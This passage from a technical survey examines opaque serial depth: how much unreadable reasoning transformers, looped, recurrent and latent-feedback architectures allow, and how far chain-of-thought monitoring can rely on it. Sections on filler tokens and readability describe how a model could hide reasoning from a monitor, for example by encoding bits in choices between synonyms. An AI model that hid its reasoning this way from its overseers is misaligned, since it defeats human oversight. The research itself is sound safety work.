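| Multiply by the output matrix | 12 | 10 |
| Normalize and add to the old vector | 18 | 3 |
| Normalize again | 17 | 0 (in parallel) |
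| Feed-forward network | 28 | 25 |
| Normalize and add to the old vector | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 169 | 73 |

The four layers that attend to the whole context take 181 and 79 steps. Reading in a token and choosing the next one takes another 48 and 32 steps per pass.

Most of the difference comes from normalization, which accounts for about half of the first count and almost none of the second. Delaying a division doesn't require the more powerful gates, so most of this reduction would also be possible under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition. Unlike Redwood, they were looking for any reasonable circuit rather than a shallow one. The true minimum could be lower under either definition.

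Depths are therefore comparable only if they are calculated in the same way and with the same effort. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated by the same method. Redwood Research also proposes that companies publish how they identify architectures that allow much more hidden reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the baseline measure.

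### What counts as readable

The count depends on which points in the computation we judge people can read, and this judgment can change the result far more than the choice of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "readable" has no precise technical definition, and they suggest two kinds of evidence for deciding.

Researchers can test whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from its chain of thought alone. For example, they can alter some prompts in a known way and check whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought can identify which ones they altered. They can also replace the chain of thought with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have been using something in the text other than its ordinary meaning, although unfamiliar wording can also hurt performance by itself.

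The other is what training has rewarded. Imitating human writing favours ordinary meanings, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, pushes the text towards whatever helps solve them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that this pressure is still much weaker than that of imitation, but that greatly expanding reinforcement learning could change this.

Redwood Research turns the second kind of evidence into a rule. It counts a model's outputs as readable if they meet these conditions:

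1. Before any other training, the model learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people understand, which includes code and images as well as text.
2. Practically all the possible outputs are tokens that got their meaning from that training. A developer may not add new tokens without a human meaning, or let the model pass on vectors.
3. The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

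Another condition, which Redwood considers probably redundant, is that backpropagation (the procedure that calculates how to adjust a network's weights) does not run from later computation back through the tokens. If it did, training would shape the tokens into whatever the next forward pass could use best, regardless of what they mean to people.

The rule's main advantage is that a company can apply it before training a model. But it doesn't take the text into account, so a model whose chain of thought turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning would still have the same low depth. A low figure therefore supports the premise that a forward pass has few serial steps, but not the premise that people can understand the tokens between passes.

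Redwood tentatively decided against requiring the text to stay legible, because the requirement would give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the reasoning. Under the requirement, companies also could not know a model's depth before training it.

The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model feeds back a weighted mixture of several likely tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood would not, because nothing in training gave such mixtures a meaning. For a model that reasons for 1,000 steps, their counts of the serial steps between readable tokens would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

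The same problem arises in an existing system, Google's DiffusionGemma. The model starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, passing the current tokens and a vector for each position from one round to the next. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 23,571 if these intermediate states are readable and 608,016 if they aren't. Those figures are 1.1 and 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the higher figure to about a third.

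To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to information about a few tokens. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not reduce the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The tokens above the 3% cutoff were mostly guesses at the final text at or near that position. The top eight included many that made no sense, apparently because the model was often almost certain of its first choice and the other seven were arbitrary.

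This is good evidence that little is hidden in the current DiffusionGemma's vectors. Redwood still classes the model as high-depth because training did not give the vectors a human meaning, and it expects this kind of inspection to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on details of this model's design and training, and that a lot of reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors much harder to read. The lower figure describes what the model seems to do now, though its architecture would allow the higher one.

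A readable state also doesn't necessarily show the reasoning that produced it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text contains the answer 8 after one round and 7 after the next. The text shows that the guess changed, but not why.

### How fast depth grows

Redwood Research finds that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The claim about closed models is a guess, since companies don't publish their architectures. The figure of 21,235 for a Gemma 4 model doesn't contradict the finding about open models, because it comes from the other group's calculator, which counts many more steps per layer.

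Its estimate of growth combines three relationships:

1. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters.
2. According to a well-known 2022 study of how to spend computing power in training, the number of active parameters should grow as the square root of the computation used. Depth would then grow as the eighth root of training computation.
3. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold per year.

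If depth grew fivefold every eight years, it would grow by about 22% per year, double every three to four years, and take more than eleven years to increase tenfold.

This is a projection, not a measured trend. When Redwood plotted the depth of open models by date, it found no significant growth in recent years. The estimate also assumes that developers keep building standard transformers. Running the same layers twice would double a model's depth, and passing vectors instead of tokens from step to step could multiply it by a thousand or more.

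So far, developers have increased serial computation mainly by letting models write more. By Redwood's count, Gemma 3 1B can carry out a chain of nearly two million steps while writing 1,000 tokens, but it has to produce a token at least once every 1,954 steps.

### Where the measure goes wrong

Nearly all the steps in a depth of 17,000 are arithmetic inside large sums, so that depth does not mean a model can think through a plan with 17,000 steps. In the construction for tracking five objects, each doubling of the list takes four layers, or around 700 steps by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count. If working out one move of a plan takes at least one layer, Gemma 3 1B can work out at most 26 moves in a pass, despite its depth of 4,490.

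Depth does not measure what a model has learned. The calculator gives the same result for a fully trained model and for one with random weights. Two models of equal depth could differ greatly in what they can do without writing, since one may have learned a better method or may do more work in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues consider direct tests of this ability an important complement to calculating depth. But a model may do badly on these tests because it doesn't use its full ability or because the researchers asked in the wrong way.

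The figures are upper bounds, so they are most useful when they are low. A low bound proves that a model has few serial steps between readable points, but a bound may be high just because nobody has found a shallower circuit or because the extra steps do nothing important.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has a high step count that means little. It is much deeper than other models with similar architectures because it uses a normalization routine called the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 steps to Redwood's count. The model runs it twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds 100 · 2 · 61 = 12,200 steps, the largest part of its total depth.

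Each run takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot contain any planning. Redwood accepts that the result shows a flaw in its definition. Leaving out the routine shortens the longest path by 25%, which is less than the full 12,200 steps, presumably because other operations that run alongside the routine are almost as deep.

One repair would be to allow gates with 256-bit inputs, so that a whole run of the routine fits into a single gate. But parts of the network that learn could then also shrink to a single step. To prevent this, the definition would have to treat the model's weights as inputs to the circuit instead of building them into the gates. Redwood also suggests weighting each path by the amount of computation along it, but has not worked this out. For now, Redwood would let companies argue for exceptions by disclosing how much computation and how many learned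 parameters a routine uses.

Kimi-K3, another open model, is a less clear case. It is unusually deep for its number of layers because it replaces some of its attention with a form of recurrence. Redwood thinks this depth is a reason for some concern, though probably a weaker one than the same depth from ordinary layers. Opaque serial depth counts both kinds of depth equally, so a twofold or threefold difference between unlike architectures is hard to interpret, though a difference of a hundredfold or more is still clear.

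## Accounting for written reasoning and filler tokens

In a standard transformer, only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero, since the next pass can apply all its layers to that result.

A series of passes linked only by tokens can compute a lot, even though a token holds far less information than an internal vector. Theorists established this by showing how a transformer could imitate a circuit or a Turing machine through its written tokens.

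### One gate of a circuit per token

Li and colleagues take any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and number the gates so that each one comes after its inputs. The transformer writes the gates' values in that order, one token per gate. The vector that encodes each position contains the current gate's number, the next gate's type, and the numbers of the next gate's two inputs.

Take a circuit that computes "not x₁, and x₂". The input bits count as gates 1 and 2, gate 3 is NOT of gate 1, and gate 4 is AND of gates 2 and 3. If the input is 0 and 1, the model proceeds as follows:

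1. Position 2 holds the instruction "next, NOT of gate 1". Attention fetches the 0 at position 1, the feed-forward network turns it into a 1, and the model writes 1.
2. That 1 is now the input at position 3, which holds the instruction "next, AND of gates 2 and 3". Attention fetches two 1s, and the model writes 1, which is the answer.

Each pass does the same small computation, so the number of layers stays fixed however deep the circuit is. The number of tokens depends on the circuit's size, not its depth, so a thousand gates take a thousand tokens whether they form a chain or a shallow circuit.

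The construction works even with constant precision, provided the vectors' dimension grows as log n so that every position gets a distinct label. A constant-precision model can solve only problems in AC0 without written steps, but with polynomially many it can solve every problem in P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits of any depth, which includes all of P. The position vectors encode the instructions, so each input length needs its own transformer. Like other non-uniform classes, P/poly also includes problems that no algorithm can solve.

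Li and colleagues also prove an exact equivalence for models with logarithmic precision and vectors whose size may grow as any power of n. Such a model writing T tokens has the same power as a circuit with about T gates, each of which can perform any TC0 computation. So the model can do a lot of parallel work between two tokens, but it must write tokens to build on that work in sequence.

### One step of a Turing machine per token

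In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use one set of weights for inputs of every length. Their simplest case is a machine with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups. After reading the list of swaps, the model writes the starting arrangement. In each later pass, it fetches the next swap from the list, applies it to the arrangement it has just written, and writes the result.

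Their Turing machine simulation follows the outline given earlier, and each token also records the machine's new state. Suppose the head starts in cell 0, writes a and moves right, writes b and moves left, then writes c and moves right. The moves add up to +1, so the head is now in cell 1. It wrote b the last time it was there, so it reads b next.

The difficult part is matching one cell number with another. Attention returns averages, so a sum of 3 comes out as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/50 at position 50. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with transformers' existing normalization step. From x/i and 1/i, the model forms the vector (x, 1, −x, −1)/i and rescales it to length 1. This removes i, so the number x gives the same vector at every position. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if their numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

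The differences can be tiny. For 3 and 4 the product is 0.997, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, too close for a 32-bit floating-point number to distinguish from 1. The construction also assumes that attention averages over the top-scoring positions, that no position attends to itself, and that a layer can normalize a chosen part of its vector. It shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but it doesn't show that real models reason this way.

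Merrill and Sabharwal also prove upper bounds on what a transformer can compute with t written steps. A computer can simulate those steps with memory proportional to t + log n, because it only has to store the written text and a small workspace that it reuses for each pass. Alternatively, it can simulate them in time roughly proportional to n² + t², since each pass compares one position with all the earlier ones.

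### What different lengths allow

The table combines these results. In each row, c stands for some constant.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the model can solve | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| c log n | Only problems in AC0 | Constant precision |
| c log n | Only problems in TC0 | Logarithmic precision, numbers without an exponent |
| c · n | Tracking five objects, every other regular language, and anything a Turing machine does in linear time | Logarithmic precision, averaging attention, no attention to the current position, normalization of chosen parts |
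| c · n² | Finding whether a route exists on a full map with one-way moves | The same |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | The same |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P/poly | Constant precision, vectors that grow as log n, a separate transformer for each input length |

With linearly many steps, a model also cannot solve problems that need much more than quadratic time or more than linear memory. This limit doesn't depend on the special assumptions about attention and normalization.

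The large change comes between logarithmic and linear length, which for a list of 1,000 items means between about 10 written steps and about 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which logarithmically many steps would help, though they did not prove a strict gap between the two lengths.

The quadratic figure for routes may be too high. It comes from running a standard search on a Turing machine, which has to move back and forth along its tape. The same search takes linear time on a computer with direct access to its memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a transformer could do it in fewer steps than the quadratic figure.

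### A test on small models

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small GPT-style models from random weights. All the models had 8 attention heads and vectors of length 512, but the number of layers varied. Each run had a million training steps, with 64 new examples per step.

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of training. Some models learned only from the final answer. Others learned to write a chain of partial results before the answer. A third group learned to predict the same partial results, called hints, at earlier positions but never got them back as input. They included this group to test whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives a model more to learn from. If so, hints should have worked as well as a chain.

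| Task | Partial results | Status in theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 2 or 7 | The total so far | In TC0 | One layer was enough for modulo 2 without a chain; for modulo 7, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, and a chain worked better on long inputs |
| Combining rearrangements of five objects | The arrangement so far | Outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than NC1 | Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing; only models with a chain did well |
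| Squaring a number repeatedly and keeping the remainder modulo a prime | The latest remainder | Similar to a problem that cryptographers believe is serial | Hard to learn without a chain; one layer was enough with it |
| Evaluating a circuit | Each gate's inputs and output | Complete for P | A chain worked better than hints, especially in shallow models |

The results fit the theory. On the three tasks that seemed serial, the model always did better with a chain than with hints, so the extra training information cannot explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues also scored chains strictly, counting one as correct only if the model predicted every token in it.

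Two of the results are weaker evidence about the TC0 bound than they seem. In the squaring task, all the numbers were below 1,000, so the remainders start to repeat after fewer than 1,000 squarings. A constant-depth method therefore exists for numbers of a fixed size, but the models without a chain of thought failed to learn it. Training probably also contributed to the models' failure on rearrangements. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, six-layer models of the same width were trained on short lists first, and they learned to combine about 23 rearrangements without writing anything.

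### How many steps a task needs

The constructions show that a certain number of written steps is enough for a task. Proofs that a task needs at least a certain number are much rarer, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) began proving such lower bounds systematically in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, and their bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors.

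According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, parity, multiplication and finding a median each need a number of steps at least proportional to the input length, n. Deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map with one-way connections and no loops needs at least on the order of E · log V steps, where E is the number of connections and V the number of points. For 500 connections and 100 points, that is about 3,300 steps times an unknown constant.

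These bounds apply to unique hard attention, which selects one position and cannot count. Parity and multiplication are in TC0, so the circuit results do not rule out a softmax model doing them without written steps. But Amiri and colleagues note that, in experiments, transformers seem to need written steps for these tasks too. Real models may therefore depend on their chain of thought more than the TC0 bound implies.

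*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a bound that applies to any transformer, regardless of its training. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. If a chain of thought lifts a model above that ceiling, no shallow computation could have produced the chain, even approximately. The chain must therefore contain a sequence of tokens, each depending on earlier ones, that gets longer as the input does. The bound limits accuracy, whereas many earlier results only rule out getting every instance right.

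The paper tests this on tasks like the five cups, where the limit on what one forward pass can compute is known. Small transformers that wrote out a chain of thought answered correctly every time at every input length, with or without reinforcement learning. Erasing the chain lowered their accuracy to chance.

Even so, the number of steps can grow with n and still be small in practice. By the earlier construction, a model with 80 layers can combine about 262,000 rearrangements in one pass. If it wrote down the arrangement after every 262,000, a list of a million would take about four written tokens. So a monitor can't work out how much text to expect from a particular model just from a proof that the chain must grow with the task.

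### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can also run a model many times on the same question and combine the answers. If many short chains of written reasoning could replace a long one, a model might avoid the long one by working in parallel. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies this on maps with two separate parts. Exactly one of two destinations can be reached from a given starting point, and the model must say which.

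They prove that if TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing, while one chain of polynomial length always succeeds. Each short chain is a TC0 computation, and counting the votes adds only a few levels to the circuit. The theorem assumes independent chains. Copies of a model that read one another's text could build on it, as a single model does with its own chain.

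To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which an algorithm learns about the map only by naming a point and receiving a list of its neighbours. Suppose the map consists of two separate paths of 100 steps each, with the start and the destinations at their ends. An algorithm can always find the answer with 99 queries. With 49 or fewer, its accuracy is exactly 50%, the same as guessing, so taking a vote across runs doesn't help.

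They then trained four-layer models on maps made up of several stages, each with a short path, a longer path and a dead end. Some models learned to write the shortest route, some any route, and some a full search, including the wrong turns. With five stages, the models that wrote a full search were always right. Those trained to write any route produced a valid one 11.2% of the time, and those trained to write the shortest route never did.

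The models that aimed for the shortest route seemed to choose branches at random. The first junction has three options and each later one has four, so the chance of guessing every branch correctly is 1/(3 × 4⁴), or 1 in 768. At that rate, a model would need about 530 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Three open 32-billion-parameter language models showed a similar pattern on a smaller map. Without a chain of thought, they only guessed. They needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better, partly because they first described their approach at length. Running them more times helped only once each run was long enough.

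Reinforcement learning also lengthened the chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues started with a model trained to write any route on maps with three stages, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own chains that reached a destination. After four rounds, the share of valid chains had risen from 21% to 92%. The model had also started to backtrack from dead ends, which never happened in its original training data. This is some evidence that training for success makes a model write more when it cannot compute far enough ahead in one pass.

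The simplified model is unproven, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes that a transformer can look only a short way beyond the points it has already written down. That seems true of these four-layer models, but the graph search construction described earlier looks 129 steps ahead with ten layers, so deeper models may be able to write much less.

### Filler tokens

A filler token, such as a dot, takes up a position in the text but adds no information. The network can process all the filler tokens in one pass because their content is known in advance. In the grid introduced at the start, they add columns but no rows. Even if the model emits the dots one at a time, they carry nothing from the last layer back to the first, because each dot would have been the same whatever the last layer computed.

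This holds only if the model has no choice about which filler token to write. If it could write either a dot or a comma, each token could carry one bit, which is all the gate-by-gate construction needs per token, so the apparent filler could serve as an encoded chain of thought.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in log-time uniform TC0. The proof is for transformers with averaging attention, logarithmic precision, and layers that can select part of a vector before normalizing it. Svete and colleagues later obtained a similar result for softmax attention.

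The proof uses the logic that is equivalent to TC0, and assigns one filler token to each way of assigning positions to a formula's variables. For example, the statement "some a comes before some b" involves two positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 100² = 10,000 pairs of positions, so the model gets 10,000 filler tokens. It checks all the pairs in parallel, one at each filler token, and a later layer computes whether any pair passed. A statement about three positions would take a million filler tokens for the same prompt. The number of layers depends only on how deeply the formula is nested.

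Filler tokens can also compensate for masking. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a masked model with ℓ layers can reproduce an unmasked one if it gets ℓ · n filler tokens, where n is the length of the prompt. The filler tokens form ℓ blocks of length n, and the tokens in each block attend to the entire previous block. For a 32-layer model and a 1,000-token prompt, the construction uses 32,000 filler tokens.

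*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reaches the same classes by building circuits directly. Its construction uses one filler token for each gate and one for each wire. As in the circuit-evaluating transformer described earlier, each level of gates takes two layers, so a model with 80 layers could evaluate a circuit with 40 levels, however many gates each level has. Li and colleagues' chain of thought evaluates only one gate at a time, but it can handle circuits of any depth.

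No polynomial number of filler tokens can fully replace layers, at least with constant precision. London and Kanade prove that for any number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can solve more problems, even if both get polynomially many filler tokens. The proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, because theorists have long known that deeper AC0 circuits of polynomial size can compute more than shallower ones.

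Proving that filler tokens add anything is harder. London and Kanade prove it for constant precision if each input length can have its own transformer. Without filler tokens, such a model can only match circuits up to some fixed polynomial size, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. The question is open for logarithmic precision. The best lower bounds for TC0 circuits show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, and a circuit that simulates attention already uses about n².

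### Learning parity with two layers

London and Kanade also trained two-layer models with four attention heads to determine whether strings of 20 to 300 bits contain an odd number of 1s. A model can do this by checking in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on, then adding the results with alternating signs. For a string with three 1s, the first three checks give 1 and the rest give 0, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the count is odd.

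In a masked model, only the last position in the string can attend to the whole string. Filler tokens after the string add positions that can also attend to all of it, and each can do one of the checks. London and Kanade gave the models one filler token per bit.

Without filler tokens, the masked models' accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits. Models without a mask were nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and masked models with filler tokens did even better. These results are averages over three runs.

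When London and Kanade trained these models on the final answer alone, none did better than guessing at any length. They therefore also trained each filler token to give the result of its check. The masked models without filler tokens got a different hint, the parity of the string up to each position, so part of the gap between the models may come from the quality of the hints.

This need for special training probably explains the mixed results with language models. London and Kanade report that a model did better on some question-answering and mathematics tests when its developers had included up to 50 pause tokens in its initial training. Replacing an ordinary model's chain of thought with dots made the model perform worse. Li and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which writing only dots was no better than answering immediately.

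London and Kanade conclude that the risk of deceptive reasoning in filler tokens is limited, because the tokens help only with parallel problems and most examples of reasoning in training data are sequential. They also cite work that recovered the hidden content of filler tokens from a model's middle layers. The mathematical part of this argument, that filler tokens help only with parallel problems, is stronger than the rest, because developers could deliberately train models to use the tokens for parallel reasoning. Some planning is also parallel. A plan with five steps and ten options for each has only 100,000 versions, and filler tokens could give a model room to compare many of them at once if it has enough layers to check five steps.

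### Whether a reader could follow the text

The theorems show that on some tasks a transformer must pass intermediate results through its tokens, but those tokens don't have to make sense to a reader. *Ceiling of a Task* states that its results hold whether or not the chain is readable or faithful to the model's reasoning.

The constructions produce text that a monitor could not follow. The gate-by-gate model writes a string of 0s and 1s whose meaning is in the position vectors, so someone who sees 1011 cannot tell which gates the digits belong to. The tokens in the Turing machine construction name states and symbols, which make sense only to someone who knows the program.

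The transcript is still a complete record in the sense that anyone who also has the model's weights could recompute every internal vector, though they would then have to interpret those vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal's memory bound relies on the fact that a computer running the model needs to keep only the text between passes.

Ordinary language could also carry such a code. Each gate needs only one bit, which a model could in principle express by choosing between two synonyms. A fluent text about something else could hold the values of a thousand gates in a thousand such choices. The mathematics of depth doesn't rule this out, so the case that written reasoning is readable has to rest on evidence about how developers train models and what those models write.

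## Deciding whether loops or hidden state lift the bound

A standard transformer can lengthen a chain of dependent steps only by writing a token and reading it back. Other architectures can run the same layers again, carry a hidden state from one position to the next, or feed internal vectors back into the first layer. Such an architecture lifts this limit if the number of unreadable steps it can run in sequence grows with the length of the input or the answer. A long enough text then gives the model room for as many hidden steps as it needs, and long reasoning no longer has to appear in words. Otherwise, the architecture is in effect a deeper transformer with the same kind of limit.

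How fast depth grows with text length also matters. Doubling the length adds only one or two steps per layer to a standard transformer, but it doubles the depth of some other architectures.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer usually has three parts: a few layers that run once at the start (the prelude), a shared block that runs several times, and a few layers that run once at the end (the coda). If s₀ is the prelude's output, loop t computes

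s_t = RMSNorm(R(W[s₀; s_(t−1)])),

where R is the shared block, W is a matrix that turns the two vectors into one, and RMSNorm rescales the result. Every loop receives s₀ again, so the prompt stays available. In the grid from the introduction, looping adds rows to every column without adding any weights. The largest model that Xiong, Chen and colleagues trained for *Truncate or Not?* (2026) has 4 prelude layers, 8 shared layers and 4 coda layers. It runs 16 layers without looping and 4 + 16 · 8 + 4 = 136 layers with 16 loops.

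With a fixed number of loops, the model is still an ordinary transformer and stays in TC0. The bound changes only if the number of loops grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens and on the order of (log n)^d loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. This class has the same gates as TC0, but its circuits may be as deep as a constant times (log n)^d. The proof has three steps:

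1. With enough filler tokens, a fixed number of layers can do any TC0 computation, which includes the simplest kind of reduction from one problem to another.
2. With log n loops, the model can also find routes on a map with one-way connections. This problem is complete for NL, which contains L, so the model can now do any reduction that needs only logarithmic memory.
3. Evaluating a given threshold circuit of depth (log n)^d is complete for TC^d under such reductions. The model translates its problem into a circuit and then evaluates the circuit level by level, using more loops for a deeper circuit.

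Svete and colleagues show that the result also holds for softmax attention and for vectors of any reasonable width. With constant precision, the class is AC^d, which has no majority gates, instead of TC^d. This difference disappears when all values of d are taken together, because the union of either series of classes is NC.

The table shows how many loops each rate of growth means for an input of 1,024 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

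| Loops for an input of length n | For n = 1,024 | What the model can solve | A problem this adds, if the classes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same for every n | TC0 | |
| log n | 10 | TC1 | Evaluating a formula; finding a route on a map |
| (log n)² | 100 | TC2 | Evaluating a threshold circuit whose depth is (log n)² |
| Any power of log n | 10, 100, 1,000, … | NC | |
| Any power of n | 1,024, about a million, … | P | Evaluating any circuit; finding the best policy under chance |

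The last row follows from Xu and Sato's proof, in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2026), that a looped transformer can evaluate a circuit with T levels in about T loops, where T may be any polynomial in n. Polynomially many loops are therefore enough for the inherently serial problems, which polylogarithmic depth probably can't solve. They aren't enough for problems that take more than polynomial time, unless the model gets a specially designed network for each input length, because an ordinary computer can run that many loops in polynomial time.

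Written reasoning of polynomial length also lets a transformer solve exactly the problems in P. So a model with enough loops could solve the same problems without writing any text. But Xu and Sato's construction needs vectors large enough to hold a value for every gate in the circuit, and a separate model for each input length.

### Loops and written steps at equal counts

The gate-by-gate construction for chain of thought writes one token for each gate. A looped transformer can compute all the gates on one level together, so the number of loops grows with the circuit's depth. A balanced formula with 1,024 inputs has 1,023 gates on 10 levels, so evaluating it takes about a thousand written tokens with the gate-by-gate construction or about ten loops with a looped transformer.

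Xu and Sato prove this gap more generally, showing that (log n)^k loops give all of TC^k, while the same number of written steps stays within TC^(k−1). When k = 2 and n = 1,024, for example, the 100 written steps split into 10 blocks of 10. Each block has only log n steps, so, as we saw earlier, a constant-depth circuit can replace it by checking all the possible texts in parallel. Ten such circuits in a row have depth proportional to log n, so the whole chain is in TC^1. If TC^1 is smaller than TC^2, some problems need more than (log n)^2 written steps but only (log n)^2 loops.

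The comparison counts steps but ignores how much computation each one takes. One loop over the whole text recomputes every position, while writing a token computes only one. Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time in practice, because a model that writes tokens spends much of its time fetching stored values from memory while its processors sit idle. This seems reasonable for short texts, but with 100,000 tokens in the context, a loop takes about 100,000 times as much arithmetic in the feed-forward layers as writing one token.

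Chain of thought has its own advantage because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Xu and Sato show that this lets a model estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a graph, and sample from some distributions that their looped models can't represent. Those looped models are deterministic, so the advantage seems to come more from randomness than from text.

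### Recurrent networks and the case of Mamba

In a recurrent network, each layer passes a hidden state from one position to the next. An unreadable path can go up to the next layer or right to the next token, but never back down, so it has at most L steps up and T steps to the right. Here L is the number of layers and T is the number of tokens. Each step involves sums over vectors of length D, which take about log D sequential operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the opaque serial depth is on the order of (L + T) log D.

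With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, the longest path has 32,794 such steps, compared with 26 layers for a transformer. The depth grows linearly with the length of the text. Much of this depth may be available before the model writes anything, because the hidden state also passes through the prompt.

Mamba is a well-known architecture that also carries a hidden state and normally runs one token at a time, but it gains very little depth. Each number in its state, called a channel, changes according to a rule of the form

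h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t,

where a_t and b_t depend on what the layer receives at position t but not on the old state. Two of these updates can merge before anyone knows the state. "Halve the number and add 3", followed by "halve the number and add 1", always has the same effect as "take a quarter of the number and add 2.5". The result has the same form as the original updates, so it can merge with its neighbour in turn. A computer can combine 32,768 updates in 15 rounds.

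Opaque serial depth depends on the shallowest circuit, so running Mamba step by step, as software usually does, doesn't increase it. Redwood Research puts the extra depth at a logarithmic factor. A Mamba layer needs about log T rounds to combine its updates, and attention also needs about log T rounds to sum over the text, so both architectures have depth of order L(log T + log D). Nonlinear recurrent networks can't be shortened this way, because two of their steps have no short combined form.

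*Testing which LLM architectures can do hidden serial reasoning*, an online post, found the same weakness in a small experiment. The model receives words such as "two" and "double". Its visible task is to keep a running count of their letters modulo 5, writing down each intermediate result. Its hidden task is to apply the words as instructions to a number modulo 5, without writing anything about this number until the end.

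In the post's experiments, a 4-layer Mamba unexpectedly did worse on the hidden task than a 4-layer transformer, because Mamba's channels don't affect one another. Suppose one channel represents the value 2 and another represents 4. When the word "double" arrives, the 4 channel should switch on if the 2 channel was on, but it has no access to the 2 channel. Changing the recurrence so that channels could interact allowed the model to learn the task. Removing the nonlinear function that came with this change made the model slightly better.

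This supports the explanation of Mamba's weakness, but not the post's conclusion that Mamba is incapable of hidden reasoning. Mamba can still compute across its layers. The hidden task also has a constant-depth solution, because additions and multiplications modulo 5 are solvable in the sense used for the clock-face puzzle. So both small models failed at least partly because of their training. In the same setup, transformers needed about three more layers for each additional hidden step.

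The version without the nonlinear function is still shallow in theory, because each of its updates is a matrix multiplication, and these can merge in pairs too. But for a state of 1,000 numbers, merging two matrices takes about a billion multiplications, compared with about 2,000 for two of Mamba's updates.

The channels in a DeltaNet layer interact, but each update can only erase the value stored under one key and write a new one. Redwood says this adds a polylogarithmic factor to the depth, slightly more than Mamba's. Merging matrices in a tree takes log T rounds of about log D steps each, so L layers have a depth on the order of L · log T · log D.

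These layers show why the ability to solve problems outside TC0 is a poor test for hidden planning. Some linear recurrent networks can solve NC1-complete problems, which a transformer probably can't do in one pass. But their depth grows only with powers of the logarithm of the text length, so unlike nonlinear recurrent networks, they don't allow a long chain of arbitrary steps.

### Feeding hidden vectors back into the model

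Latent chain of thought goes further. In COCONUT, a design that Meta researchers published in 2024, the model takes the vector at the top of the last position and uses it directly as the input for the next position, where a token would normally go. The unreadable path can now return from the last layer to the first. If the model does this T_cot times before it writes readable text, the depth is on the order of

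L · T_cot · (log T + log D).

Gemma 3 1B can do nearly two million sequential steps while writing 1,000 tokens, by Redwood Research's count. If latent steps replaced those tokens, the whole chain would be unreadable.

In theory, latent steps of this kind are as powerful as loops. Xu and Sato prove that (log n)^k latent steps also give exactly TC^k. One vector can hold many intermediate results, and other theorists have shown that this lets a model follow several routes on a map at once.

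Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume for their formula that the vectors are unreadable, but say that this isn't certain. The logit lens, which converts an internal vector into the tokens that the model's output layer would assign to it, might work on these vectors too. Under Redwood's rule, these vectors and new tokens without a human meaning both count as unreadable, so the same formula applies to models that reason in such tokens.

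The full-bandwidth transformer combines latent feedback with ordinary text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the last hidden vector h_(t−1) with the vector e_t of the token the model has just written. The next input is

W_H h_(t−1) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The function σ turns each number from the token into a value between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the corresponding number from the hidden vector gets through. This takes two extra matrix multiplications per token, less than 1% of the cost of a forward pass.

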